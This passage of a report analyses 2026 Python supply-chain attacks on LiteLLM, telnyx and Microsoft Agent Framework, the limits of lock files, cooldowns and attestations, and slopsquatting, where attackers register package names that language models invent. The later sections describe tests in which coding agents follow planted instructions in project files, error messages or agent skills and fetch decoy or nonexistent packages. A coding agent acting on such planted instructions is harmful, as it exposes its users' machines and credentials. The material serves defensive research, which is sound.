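| Any version | 283 | Yes |
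| A minimum version, with no maximum | 1,388 | Yes |
| A range that included 1.82 | 383 | Yes |
| A range that ended before 1.82 | 74 | No |
| One exact, safe version | 209 | No |

The 383 packages in the third row had set a maximum version, but a typical maximum, such as "below 2.0", guards against changes that break a program and still allows a malicious minor release.

The figure is a poor measure of how careful these packages' authors were. Library authors usually allow a range of versions on purpose, because two libraries that require different versions of LiteLLM cannot be installed together. Setting exact versions, called pinning, is mainly the responsibility of the person building the final application.

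The usual way to do this is with a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package the application uses, including indirect dependencies. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so it changes if the file does. Later installations use the recorded versions and reject any file whose hash doesn't match. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` does not produce a proper lock file, because it records versions without hashes.

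A lock file made before March 24 would have kept out both malicious versions. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because its build used pinned dependencies. The coding tool Aider, which pinned an older version of LiteLLM, was also safe.

But a lock file only preserves the versions chosen when it was last updated. Someone who updated theirs at noon on March 24 would have recorded 1.82.8 and its hash, and the malicious file would have passed every later check. Snyk makes the same point about pip's hash checking. The attackers published with a valid token, so the file users received was exactly the one PyPI listed.

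A lock file also protects only the project it belongs to. McMahon's project pinned LiteLLM to a safe version, but the malicious version came in through a separate tool that Cursor had started.

### Waiting three days

A cooldown deals with both of these gaps. It makes the installer ignore any release younger than a chosen age, in the hope that someone will have discovered a malicious one by then. William Woodruff argued for cooldowns in November 2025, as *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) recounts. PyPI gives three days as an example and recommends setting the cooldown once for the whole machine, so that it covers every use of the installer. The installer uv already supported cooldowns, and PyPI announced that pip would support them in version 26.1.

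An installer with a 72-hour cooldown would have skipped LiteLLM version 1.82.7, which was 2 hours and 32 minutes old when PyPI quarantined it. The installer would have chosen an older, clean version, regardless of how LiteLLM was requested. Even a three-hour cooldown would have been enough. Datadog Security Labs found that a 12-hour cooldown would have stopped two well-known attacks on npm packages, though it notes that a week is the usual recommendation.

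The same setting would not have protected LiteLLM's own pipeline, which got Trivy from a Linux package manager that pip's settings don't affect. A cooldown on new releases also may not help against a redirected tag, because the version number stays the same. For tools used in pipelines, PyPI recommends specifying the exact copy of the code by its hash.

Cooldowns also delay security fixes. A company that waits three days before installing each release leaves known flaws open for three more days, and attackers can learn about those flaws from the announcement of the fix. PyPI therefore advises combining a cooldown with a scanner that reports known flaws, and letting urgent updates bypass the wait. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that update dependencies automatically, exempt security fixes by default.

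The more interesting objection is that people with cooldowns depend on others to install the bad release first, so it is unclear who would find the malware if everybody waited. The essay *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* makes this objection, though it accepts that most attacks come to light within days. Brockmeier (2026) found in April that the complaint was spreading along with the use of cooldowns.

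One reply is that people other than the victims can find the malware. On a programmers' forum, in a thread carlana started about the essay, a participant who claims to have written the original post on cooldowns argued that security companies scan new packages for a living and want to be first to find malware, so users who wait are relying on those companies. The participant gave Trivy and LiteLLM as examples of attacks that scanners had caught.

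The LiteLLM compromise is a poor example. OSV credits McMahon with the report, and PyPI received its first report in the same minute that he wrote. If he had set a three-day cooldown on new releases, his laptop would not have crashed, and PyPI might have heard later. Security companies may have been close behind him, but the published timings don't show that they were.

Still, the case doesn't support relying on victims to find malware. McMahon noticed it only because the attackers made a mistake; otherwise, the program would have stolen his keys silently. Scanners don't depend on such mistakes, and a cooldown gives them time to examine a package before anyone runs it. But Datadog Security Labs expects that if cooldowns become common, patient attackers will write malware that stays inactive until the waiting period is over. Scanners would then have to recognize it from its code alone.

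So far the debate has favored waiting. GitHub announced in *The case for a cooldown* that its tool Dependabot now waits by default before proposing a routine update. Willison (2026), a programmer, wrote in September that cooldowns were probably "our best defense right now".

### Telnyx, and the stolen keys

On March 27, three days after the LiteLLM attack, two malicious versions of telnyx, a package developers use to add telephone services to their programs, appeared on PyPI. PyPI also traces this attack to a token exposed through Trivy. When a program imported the package, the malicious code downloaded a sound file with a second program hidden in it. That second program stole credentials and encrypted them with the same key used in the LiteLLM attack.

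This time, PyPI quarantined telnyx automatically. PyPI gives extra weight to reports from people it trusts, and enough of these reports trigger a quarantine without an administrator having to act. The telnyx versions were still available for 3 hours and 42 minutes, longer than the LiteLLM versions.

Few victims of the campaign have come forward. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models, confirmed that the malicious LiteLLM versions had affected it. Checkmarx and the European Commission were victims of the Trivy attack instead. The thieves took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from one of the Commission's cloud accounts.

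Much larger numbers appeared in August 2026. CloudSEK had obtained about 434,000 files that it believed the attackers had captured, and it matched them to more than 2,500 organizations, including NVIDIA, Siemens and Volkswagen. The Hacker News stressed that this was not a count of victims. A match means that a captured file probably came from an organization's systems, but it doesn't show that anyone used the credentials in the file. Some files contained no credentials, and SOCRadar's copy of the data lists 2,242 pipeline runs for Volkswagen but no secrets.

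Reports were mostly wrong to present these figures as the damage from LiteLLM. SOCRadar examined dated records for 2,188 of the organizations and found that 2,085 (95%) had appeared before March 24, the day of the LiteLLM attack, and only 103 first appeared that day. The malicious LiteLLM versions did not exist before then, so the earlier leaks must have come from a previous stage of the campaign. The first records date from 18 minutes after the malicious Trivy release. The records come from build pipelines, however, so they may miss people whose keys were stolen from a laptop or a server.

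Stolen keys keep working until their owners replace them. The FBI warned on July 2 that criminals were likely to use the campaign's stolen credentials long after the original thefts, and SOCRadar found someone on Telegram offering more than 150 gigabytes of the data for sale. From the start, the group had used keys stolen from one project to get into the next. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) calls the result the longest series of software supply chain attacks ever.

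Australian police announced on August 27 that they had charged two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, with a total of 14 offenses. They allege that both were "principal participants" in TeamPCP and received cryptocurrency for their work. Police estimated that the whole campaign compromised more than 1,000 organizations, exposed 500,000 credentials and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to The Record's *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*. They did not rule out further arrests. Less than two months later, an unidentified attacker published another malicious version of LiteLLM (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*).

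## The LiteLLM and Microsoft Agent Framework compromises of autumn 2026

After the March attack, in which the attackers took a stored PyPI token, LiteLLM replaced such tokens with Trusted Publishing. But on October 21, 2026, its new release pipeline published a malicious version of the package. Less than four weeks later, two malicious versions of Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents, appeared on PyPI.

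### What Trusted Publishing and attestations check

Trusted Publishing replaces a stored PyPI token with an identity check at each release:

1. The package's owner registers a GitHub repository, and a workflow in it, with PyPI.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token containing the names of the repository and workflow and the commit (the saved version of the code) it is running from.
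3. The workflow sends the identity token to PyPI, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the names with the registered ones.
4. If they match, PyPI returns an upload token that expires after 15 minutes.

The workflow can use the same kind of identity token to make an attestation, which is a signed statement of the file's name and hash. It creates a temporary key, and Sigstore, a free public signing service, issues a certificate linking that key to the workflow. The workflow signs the statement with the key, then discards the key. PyPI checks the attestation when it receives the file and shows the details on its website. A user can confirm that the file is the one the workflow signed and see which repository and commit the workflow ran from.

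No step in this process checks what the code does. GitHub confirms the workflow's identity, Sigstore certifies its key, and the workflow signs whatever file it has just built.

Trusted Publishing does not stop every attack that uses compromised developer accounts. These accounts also control the repository and its workflows, so an attacker who takes over the right ones can have the workflow publish a malicious package. Mozilla.ai, which makes a competitor to LiteLLM called any-llm, uses Trusted Publishing, and none of its maintainers holds a PyPI token. Its *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* concludes that nobody could use a compromised developer account to publish a malicious package, but this is true only of direct uploads.

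LiteLLM announced its new pipeline on March 30. According to the security company Penligent, the changes included isolated environments, a separation between testing and releasing, Trusted Publishing, signed container images and release tags that nobody could move to a different image. These changes dealt with most of what had gone wrong in March, but the October attacker got in through an internal tool for AI agents.

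### A leaked key and the owner's token

Jensen and Wang (2026), LiteLLM's director of security and one of its engineers, give the company's account of the attack in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. On May 27, someone at the company committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to the company's deployment of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents write code and propose it on GitHub.

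The team soon noticed, overwrote the commit and decided which keys to revoke, but they never revoked the master key. Overwriting a commit that has been public is not enough, because anyone may already have copied it.

The key kept working for four and a half months. On October 10, the attacker used it to get into the platform and found a much more powerful secret there, the GitHub token that the agents needed to open pull requests. The token came from the account of the person who owned LiteLLM's whole GitHub organization, although LiteLLM could have created a separate account for the agents with few permissions. It had been issued through GitHub's command-line program, and GitHub treats such tokens as having already passed two-factor login. Unlike people using the website, holders of these tokens don't have to confirm their identity again before making sensitive changes.

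The attacker now had an owner's access to every LiteLLM repository and used it to collect more secrets. The attacker added commits to branches of internal repositories to start workflows that sent out whatever tokens the build pipelines held. These included GitHub tokens belonging to two engineers with maintainer privileges. The attacker also got into several other internal systems and searched them mainly for keys to AI companies' models.

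The security company Socket also found traces of this stage. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (Zanki, 2026) dates the workflows to 11 days before the malicious release, which fits LiteLLM's date of October 10.

Some early reports describe a different route. In *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, a summary posted on a Korean PyTorch forum, Park (2026) writes that the attacker found a developer's GitHub token in the logs of an internal LiteLLM server exposed to the internet. LiteLLM itself believed this on the day of the attack, but it has since said that some of its early updates were wrong and that Jensen and Wang's account replaces them.

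### The release and its approval

LiteLLM publishes from a separate repository, the releaser, which fetches the package's source code, builds it and uploads the result. The attacker first proposed a change that would make the releaser fetch code from a malicious repository. The releaser had strict approval rules and the attacker couldn't get the change approved, so they used the owner's token to disable the rules and pushed the change directly.

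Tokens stolen over the internet would not normally have been enough to make a release. An authorized engineer had to start each release, and a special account that worked only from a physical device in LiteLLM's office had to approve it. But earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule because it was making more releases than usual. Any engineer could now start a release, and any other engineer could approve it. The attacker had tokens for several accounts, and used one to start the release and another to approve it.

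Jensen and Wang point out that an owner's token would have let the attacker loosen or remove the device rule anyway. They believe the attacker used separate accounts to avoid conspicuous entries in the audit log. Their argument is convincing because the attacker had already disabled one set of restrictions with the owner's token and nobody had reacted in time. Keeping the device rule would have forced the attacker to take another step that people might have noticed, but it probably would not have prevented the release.

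The underlying problem is that LiteLLM kept its safeguards in GitHub, where the organization's owner could change them. PyPI can require that a release come from a particular protected environment on GitHub, but the owner controls that environment's protections too. The token would not have given access to an approval step run by PyPI itself.

Trusted Publishing still made the attack harder. In March, the attackers needed only a copied token to upload files. In October, even with an owner's access for 11 days before the release, the attacker had to alter the releaser, disable its restrictions and use two identities to publish a package. Each of those steps gave LiteLLM a chance to catch the attack, but only if somebody was watching the repository closely.

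LiteLLM has been frank about the result, writing that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version.

### One build setting and three files

*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes how the security company SafeDep compared every file in the released source archive with LiteLLM's public history on GitHub. The only suspicious difference was one added line in the build settings file, `data = "cook"`, which made the build tool, maturin, copy a folder called `cook` into the finished package.

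The folder was not in the source archive or in any public commit. Somebody who read the archive would have found a setting that pointed to a missing folder, but no malicious code.

Most people who install LiteLLM get a pre-built package, called a wheel. LiteLLM had released seven wheels for different systems, and each contained three extra files:

| File | Size | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| `cook.pth` | 12 bytes | Made Python import `cook.py` at start-up |
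| `cook.py` | 22,252 bytes | Stole credentials |
| `sitecustomize.py` | 25,509 bytes | Started a backdoor, and contained another copy of the stealer |

The first file is the same kind of start-up hook as in March. The third uses a different feature. Every time Python starts, it runs a module called `sitecustomize` if one exists, which administrators use to adjust every Python program on a machine. This feature doesn't depend on `.pth` files, so the plan to stop Python from running code in those files would not by itself block this route.

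Pip is a Python program, so anyone who tried to repair a machine by installing a clean version over the malicious one would run the malware again. Park advises deleting the three files first.

The stealer took much the same data as its predecessor in March, and also looked for browser passwords and the credentials of AI coding tools such as Claude, Codex and Cursor. On Linux, it could read the environment variables of other running programs.

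A larger change was that the stealer was written for LiteLLM's database layout. If it found the address of a gateway's database, it copied the two tables that hold the keys for AI providers. A company could therefore lose all of these keys even if it kept them out of environment variables and files. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, calls them the most valuable keys in a company's AI systems.

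The stealer encrypted what it found and sent it to `litellm.dev`, a lookalike of LiteLLM's real domain, which ends in `.ai`. Somebody had registered the lookalike on October 13, three days after the owner's token was stolen.

The backdoor worked only on Linux and macOS. Once an hour it read a server's address from a file on GitHub, ran the stealer again, and then downloaded and ran code from that server. Keeping the address on GitHub let the attacker change servers by editing one file. It also meant the backdoor's first connection went to a site that many companies cannot block because their developers need it.

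### Who received it

The release reached people through PyPI and through two registries of container images, Docker Hub and GitHub's own, GHCR. Park gives these times for October 21:

| Where | What was malicious | Available (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | All seven wheels of version 1.107.0 | 11:39 to 13:23 |
| GHCR | Three images, each under four tags | 11:46 to 13:51 |
| Docker Hub | Images under the same four tags | 11:46 to 14:20 |

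The four tags were `v1.107.0`, `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable`. The project moves the last three from one release to the next, so a company that starts its gateway from `latest` could have received the malicious version by setting up a new server that morning. LiteLLM's fixed release tags on Docker Hub prevent an attacker from replacing an old version, but they did not help here because the malicious version was new.

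LiteLLM's official images were not affected in March because their build used pinned dependencies. In October, the images came from the same altered source as the wheels, so they contained the malware too. LiteLLM had adopted Cosign to sign its images, but this didn't help because the official pipeline had signed the infected ones. Enterprise customers, who get LiteLLM from a private registry, were not affected.

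LiteLLM learned of the malicious release shortly before 13:00, a little over an hour after publication. Park credits researchers at the security company Upwind with the first report. October is therefore a better example than March for people who argue that security companies will find malware while everyone else waits out a cooldown. Even a two-hour cooldown would have kept pip from installing 1.107.0, but it would not have protected people who pulled a container image. The images on Docker Hub stayed available longest, because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them.

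Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version. Martin writes that the attack "is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users", but the download count can't establish that, for the same reasons as in the earlier cases. The count also excludes people who got LiteLLM as a container image.

Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker began testing stolen credentials for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, to see which of Amazon's AI models each account could use. Wiz connects this with "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models on a stolen cloud account and leave its owner with the bill. The testing is better evidence of real harm, because it shows that at least some machines lost working or recently working credentials. As of October 26, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach.

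LiteLLM responded by removing everyone from its GitHub organization except one account it could be sure of. It also began revoking every token for its internal systems and suppliers, and replaced the key it used to sign container images. In mid-November, it moved to "keyless" signing, in which the pipeline signs with a temporary key tied to the pipeline's identity, much as it does for a PyPI attestation. This prevents a thief from stealing a signing key and using it later, but it would not have stopped the October release, because the attacker never needed to take the key out of the pipeline.

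### Microsoft Agent Framework

On November 17, somebody published versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 of `agent-framework`, the package that installs Microsoft Agent Framework's components together. These were releases of the real package, which Fadilpašić (2026) describes as hijacked in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. According to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*, users were exposed from 20:35 to roughly 21:20 UTC, after which neither version was on PyPI.

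The malware ran every time Python started, as in both LiteLLM attacks. Microsoft's own researchers had analyzed this method only weeks before, in a study of LiteLLM's start-up hooks published on October 23, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026).

People who build agents with Microsoft's framework are likely to run them on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, so the attackers made the stealer look for secrets from Azure, Azure DevOps (Microsoft's build pipeline service) and GitHub Actions. In an Azure DevOps pipeline, it could take the token the job runs with and the connections the pipeline uses to reach other services. An Azure virtual machine was at risk if it had a managed identity, which lets programs on the machine get cloud credentials without a stored password.

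Version 1.26.2 also tried to steal the GitHub identity tokens that Trusted Publishing depends on, from any workflow with permission to request one. If the infected workflow was registered to publish a package, a thief might be able to pass PyPI's identity check and publish under that project's name. The thief would have to act quickly because the tokens are short-lived, but the attack on mistralai in May had already shown that malware inside a pipeline can do this kind of thing fast enough.

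This compromise probably had far fewer victims than the LiteLLM one. Aikido gives about 190,000 downloads a month for the package, or roughly 260 an hour, which suggests about 200 downloads in the 45 minutes of exposure. That estimate averages over all versions and times of day, and 20:35 UTC falls in the working afternoon in much of the United States, but the total is still likely to be in the hundreds. However, a few hundred build pipelines can hold many secrets, and Aikido considers pipelines the most serious risk.

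People who had pinned version 1.26.0 were safe, while an open-ended requirement such as `agent-framework>=1.26` would have let both malicious releases in.

### What an attestation leaves open

An attestation is evidence of where a file came from. An installer that required one from the right workflow would have rejected LiteLLM's malicious versions in March, because the attackers uploaded them directly. But it would have accepted LiteLLM 1.107.0 if the pipeline had attested to it, because that file did come from the project's pipeline. It would have accepted the first two malicious Ultralytics releases for the same reason.

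LiteLLM's use of a separate releaser repository also makes attestations less informative. An attestation records the commit that the publishing workflow ran from. If that workflow fetches the package's source from a different repository, the attestation identifies the releaser's commit but not the source that went into the package. To detect substituted source, a user would have to read the releaser's code at that commit and notice that it fetched from the wrong place.

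A pipeline could record the source repository and commit in a fuller attestation, and an installer could reject anything from an unexpected repository. This would have made the October attack harder. But someone who controls the workflow may also control what it records, so the record is most trustworthy when it comes from a separate service that the project's own code can't reach.

### Comparing a release with its source

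Mozilla.ai also recommends unzipping the wheel and comparing it with the source code tagged for that release. This check would have exposed the compromise of LiteLLM 1.107.0, because the wheel contained three files that were not in the public source. People discovered the Ultralytics attack through the same kind of difference.

Checking a released package against its source is harder to automate than it sounds, as SafeDep's comparison shows. The tag `v1.107.0` on GitHub pointed to a commit from 06:59 UTC on October 21, whose build settings listed the version as 1.108.0. The released source matched a later commit, from 08:50, except for five edited files. In four of them, the only change was an added line about a README file. The clean version 1.106.2 has the same edits, so LiteLLM's normal build evidently makes them.

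A tool that flagged every difference would therefore have flagged LiteLLM's legitimate releases too, and users would soon have learned to ignore it. Someone has to find the right commit and work out which changes are routine. That took skilled people at a security company, though they published their findings the same day.

A narrower check would give fewer false alarms. A scanner could compare each wheel with the project's previous one and flag any new file that runs when Python starts, since few libraries need one. This doesn't require the source. It would have caught version 1.107.0 and the second malicious release in March, but not the first, in which the attackers altered an existing module.

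Comparing a package with its source also becomes less useful when the package contains compiled code, which people can't match against the source line by line. LiteLLM has been rewriting parts of its code in Rust, a compiled language. The October attacker added ordinary Python files, one of which contained the stealer's code in compressed and encoded form. A more careful attacker could have changed the Rust code before the pipeline compiled it.

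To detect that, somebody independent of the project can rebuild the package from its public source on a separate machine and check whether the result is identical to the published file. No build of LiteLLM's public source could have produced `cook.py`, so a rebuild would have exposed version 1.107.0. A rebuild would also expose the kind of cache tampering that Ultralytics suffered, as long as the separate machine did not use the same cache.

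This works only if the same source produces exactly the same file each time, which is called a reproducible build. Compiler versions, timestamps and the order of files can cause harmless differences. A project has to remove or document these, along with edits like LiteLLM's README lines. The rebuild also takes time, and LiteLLM's malicious version was on PyPI for only 1 hour and 43 minutes. Rebuilding would protect users only if they waited for the result before installing.

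Rebuilding and comparison would have caught the Agent Framework releases only if the attackers left the public source clean. Both methods check a release against that source, which an attacker with an owner's token, like the one at LiteLLM, can change. If LiteLLM's public repository had contained the malicious files, the wheel would have matched and the rebuild would have succeeded. But any of the project's developers could then have seen the code, and the attacker chose to build from a different repository instead.

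## Package names invented by language models

The attackers who altered Ultralytics and LiteLLM first had to get into a real project's pipeline or steal its tokens. An easier attack is possible because language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and anyone can register an unused name on PyPI or npm.

1. An attacker asks a model many ordinary programming questions and notes which of the packages it recommends do not exist.
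2. The attacker registers one of those names and uploads a malicious package under it.
3. A developer asks the model a similar question and gets the same name.
4. The developer, or a coding agent working for the developer, installs the package, and its code runs on installation or import.

The mistake does little harm until somebody registers the name. Before that, pip gives an error because it cannot find the package, and the developer looks for the right one. Once somebody registers the name, the installation seems to work, without an error.

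Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term slopsquatting for this attack, as *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) notes. In typosquatting, an older trick, the attacker instead registers a likely misspelling of a real package's name and waits for a person to type it by mistake.

### The 2024 measurements

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) ran the main study of invented names, *We Have a Package for You!*, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They gave 16 models programming tasks in Python and JavaScript and collected 576,000 code samples. Three of the models were commercial models from OpenAI, and the other 13 were open models such as CodeLlama and DeepSeek Coder. About half the tasks were questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. A language model wrote the rest from descriptions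 of popular packages.

The name a program imports can differ from the name a user installs, so it is hard to tell from code alone which packages it needs. The researchers took names from any install commands in the models' answers and asked each model which packages the task required. They then compared the names with lists of every package on PyPI and npm.

Of 2.23 million package names generated by 16 language models, 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. The rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. The overall figure mostly reflects how many open models the researchers tested, and all 16 models are now old. People still cite the figure as if it were current, for example in Churchill (2026), *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*.

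### Why repetition matters more than the rate

If 5% of the packages a model names do not exist, but it never invents the same name twice, an attacker who registers one of those names will catch nobody. An attacker gains far more from a model that rarely invents names but gives the same false one to everybody who asks how to read a certain kind of file.

Spracklen and colleagues took 500 Python prompts that had already produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times, using four of the models. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, the security researcher Bar Lanyado asked 20 questions 100 times each and found less repetition, between 14% and 24% depending on the model. Either rate leaves an attacker many names to choose from.

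The recurring names were probably the models' most likely answers rather than random errors. That would explain why restricting the models to their most likely words did not lower the rate of invented names. In 2024, 81% of the invented names each came from only one of the 16 models, so an attacker also had to choose which model's users to target.

### Newer models and coding agents

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five newer models on the same set of prompts in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they named did not exist. DeepSeek's open model did about as well as the commercial ones, so the large gap between open and commercial models in 2024 had closed, at least among leading models. Earlier versions of the paper gave rates of up to 6.10%, partly because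 they counted correct import statements as invented packages.

The rate at which commercial models invent package names has therefore barely changed in two years, although the comparison is rough. Churilov took names from install commands and import statements, while most of the 2024 names came from questioning the models. The newer models may also have been trained on the prompts, which would make them look better than they are.

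Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented. They are fewer than 5% of the 2,282 different names in the study, but they account for about 42% of the times a model named a nonexistent package. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of four companies' models. Churilov estimates that a search on this scale costs about $1,160.

Small models that people run on their own computers can invent package names much more often. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in four programming languages and found that every model invented some names. For a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters, the rate was 39%.

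There is less evidence about coding agents, which can look names up before using them. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, gave agents a project that used Celery, a popular Python package, without naming it in the instructions. All seven models worked out the right name every time, but an obscure or recent package would be a harder test. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, tested agents running the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but they measured how often the agents chose outdated versions and did not report a rate for invented names.

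An agent can also seem careful when it has only reacted to a failed installation. In one of Bagmar and Saraf's tests, the instructions for a Rust project contained a misspelled package name. Two of the three models fixed the spelling only after the installation failed, which happened because nobody had registered the misspelled name. If an attacker had registered it, the models would have had no failure to alert them.

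Agents make similar mistakes with other downloads. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, asked coding tools to download a recently popular GitHub project by name, without saying who owned it. Depending on the tool, 7 to 20 of 20 attempts fetched the researchers' decoy from a wrong account. New projects are hard for models because the training data may not include them. Spracklen and colleagues likewise found that models invented more packages when asked about recent topics.

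### Two harmless registrations

Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending `pip install huggingface-cli`. Hugging Face has a command-line tool called huggingface-cli, but it comes in the package `huggingface_hub`. Lanyado uploaded an empty package to PyPI under the false name, along with a second package called `blabladsa123`. People were unlikely to want the second package, so its downloads gave an idea of how much traffic came from automatic scanners.

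Lanyado counted more than 30,000 genuine downloads of the empty huggingface-cli package in three months. The instructions for a research project at Alibaba included the command to install it.

The experiment shows that a package with such a name can reach many machines, but it does not show that models led to all the downloads. Someone who knew the tool's name could have guessed the package name without a model's help. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower count, more than 15,000 downloads, and also notes that their cause is unclear.

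In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido registered `react-codeshift`, an npm name that a model had apparently made by combining two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Eriksen reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that 237 GitHub repositories already contained instructions for AI agents to install it. Aikido traces the name to a single batch of 47 AI-written agent skills, which people had copied and translated without checking.

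The empty package got only a couple of downloads a day, but some came from agents trying to follow the instructions. Improving the model that invented a package name does not remove the danger once people have copied that name into their documents.

### Malware under invented names

To confirm a slopsquatting attack, an investigator would need to show that models invented the package's name before anyone registered it, that the package was malicious, and that somebody installed it on a model's advice. None of the cases that researchers and security companies cite clearly meets all three conditions.

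Churilov's data come closest to showing an attack that used an invented name. People registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names within about six months. At least one of the new packages, on npm, contained malware, and npm removed it. There is no known victim. The attacker may have got the name from a model, but could also have thought of it independently. Researchers and defenders register such names too, so the other 24 registrations are not evidence of attacks.

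At least 23 more names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the test. Churilov's results show that models keep recommending names after a registry has removed malware from them, but because the malware came first, the results cannot show that the attackers were copying a model.

Other examples are weaker:

- Xygeni (2026) describes `unused-imports` as a malicious npm package whose name models invented in place of `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. DZone describes it as a trap for developers who confuse the two names. People could easily shorten the real name in the same way, so this may be ordinary name confusion.
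- OpenSourceMalware cites an npm package called Events Channel, with 168,000 downloads, as an invented name that an attacker exploited. The download count does not show where the users, or the attacker, got the name.
- Churchill writes that an engineer at the software company Softjourn nearly installed a malicious package that a coding agent had recommended. This would be the best example of the whole route, although the engineer stopped in time, but Churchill does not name the package and other people cannot check the account.

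Similar attacks can start from a mistake in documentation. In August 2026, researchers registered a package name that a website's files for AI agents already mentioned, and a Fortune 500 company's coding agent contacted their server within an hour, according to The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026). The agent was following written instructions, not inventing the name. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that the researchers found unclaimed references of this kind on 120 domains.

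Attackers do not seem to be rushing to register invented names. Churilov accidentally published a list of 104 names that all five models had invented, and it stayed in a public repository from April 30 to November 7, 2026. Over that period, people registered 1 of the published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, or about 1% of each. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect from publishing the names, and few people may have seen the list. Attackers who can steal a real project's publishing token, as in the LiteLLM attack, can reach far more machines that way than through most invented names.

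### Making models invent fewer names

Spracklen and colleagues tried three remedies on two open models. They added the names of suitable real packages to the prompt (retrieval), had the model check its own answer, and retrained the model on answers that contained only real packages.

| Remedy | Invented names, DeepSeek 6.7B | Invented names, CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.14% | 26.28% |
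| Retrieval | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Self-check | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Retraining | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| All three | 2.40% | 9.32% |

Retraining worked best, but it lowered DeepSeek's score on a standard coding test from 51.4% to 25.3%. Sharma and colleagues report that Djire and colleagues found retrieval reduced invented names in only 18 of 32 combinations of model and language.

Registries can also refuse risky names. When Churilov sent PyPI an earlier version of the list, PyPI found that its existing rules left only 41 of the names, well under half, open to registration.

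### Checking before installing

The simplest check is whether a package exists. YUL, a tool by Sharma and colleagues, checks the registry whenever a coding agent adds a dependency and blocks any name that is not listed. When they told Claude Code to add a nonexistent package without looking it up, YUL blocked the addition. However, an attacker can defeat this check by registering the name.

YUL also requires the newest version of every package, which conflicts with the advice to use cooldowns. While LiteLLM's malicious releases were on PyPI, YUL would have rejected a pin to an older, clean version and directed the agent to the malicious one.

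A model can also suggest a package that exists but is the wrong one. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a research paper had given as examples of invented packages, and all four were on PyPI. One was `tabula`, which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. The right package for that is `tabula-py`, while `tabula` is an unrelated program for formatting text tables, last updated in 2012.

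Checking a package's age and history is more useful. The Softjourn engineer became suspicious because the source repository was only a few days old and the package had almost no downloads. But an attacker can register a name and wait, since models will keep recommending it. A cooldown of a few days therefore offers less protection here than it would have against the LiteLLM attacks, where the package had so many users that somebody soon noticed the malware. After three months, Lanyado's empty package would have passed many simple tests of age and popularity.

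Bagmar and Saraf combined several checks in a program that runs before an agent installs anything. It checks whether the package exists, how old it is, whether its name resembles another package's, where it comes from and whether it has known flaws. The name and source checks wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most popular PyPI packages. The program caught 10 of the 11 attacks they had designed it for, but those attacks used bad instructions in a project's files, so this result does not measure protection against invented names.

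The attack the program missed was the one most like slopsquatting. The agent was shown an error message with instructions to install `data-utils`, a real package unrelated to the project. The models all refused, often because the name wasn't in the project's list of dependencies. They might be less likely to refuse if they had come up with the name themselves.

A company can avoid most of these problems by allowing only packages on an approved list. An invented name will not be on the list, even if an attacker has registered it. Spracklen and colleagues consider such lists blunt and laborious to maintain but more effective than checking whether a package exists, though they did not measure the effect. The protection also depends on careful approval, because a reviewer who only confirms that a package exists could approve the attacker's package.

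Asking a person before each installation helps only if the person has information to judge the package by. When npm's npx command needs to download a package, it shows the name and version and asks whether to proceed. Eriksen writes in *npx Confusion*, "I would've just hit y. Everyone does." A better prompt would show when the package first appeared, who publishes it, and whether the name came from the project's own files or from the model.

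Agents also need to question a package name before they install the package. In Bagmar and Saraf's tests with misspelled package names, agents tried to install the wrong package 91 times. In 68 of those cases, the agent pointed out the problem only after running the command.

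## Malicious pickle models on Hugging Face

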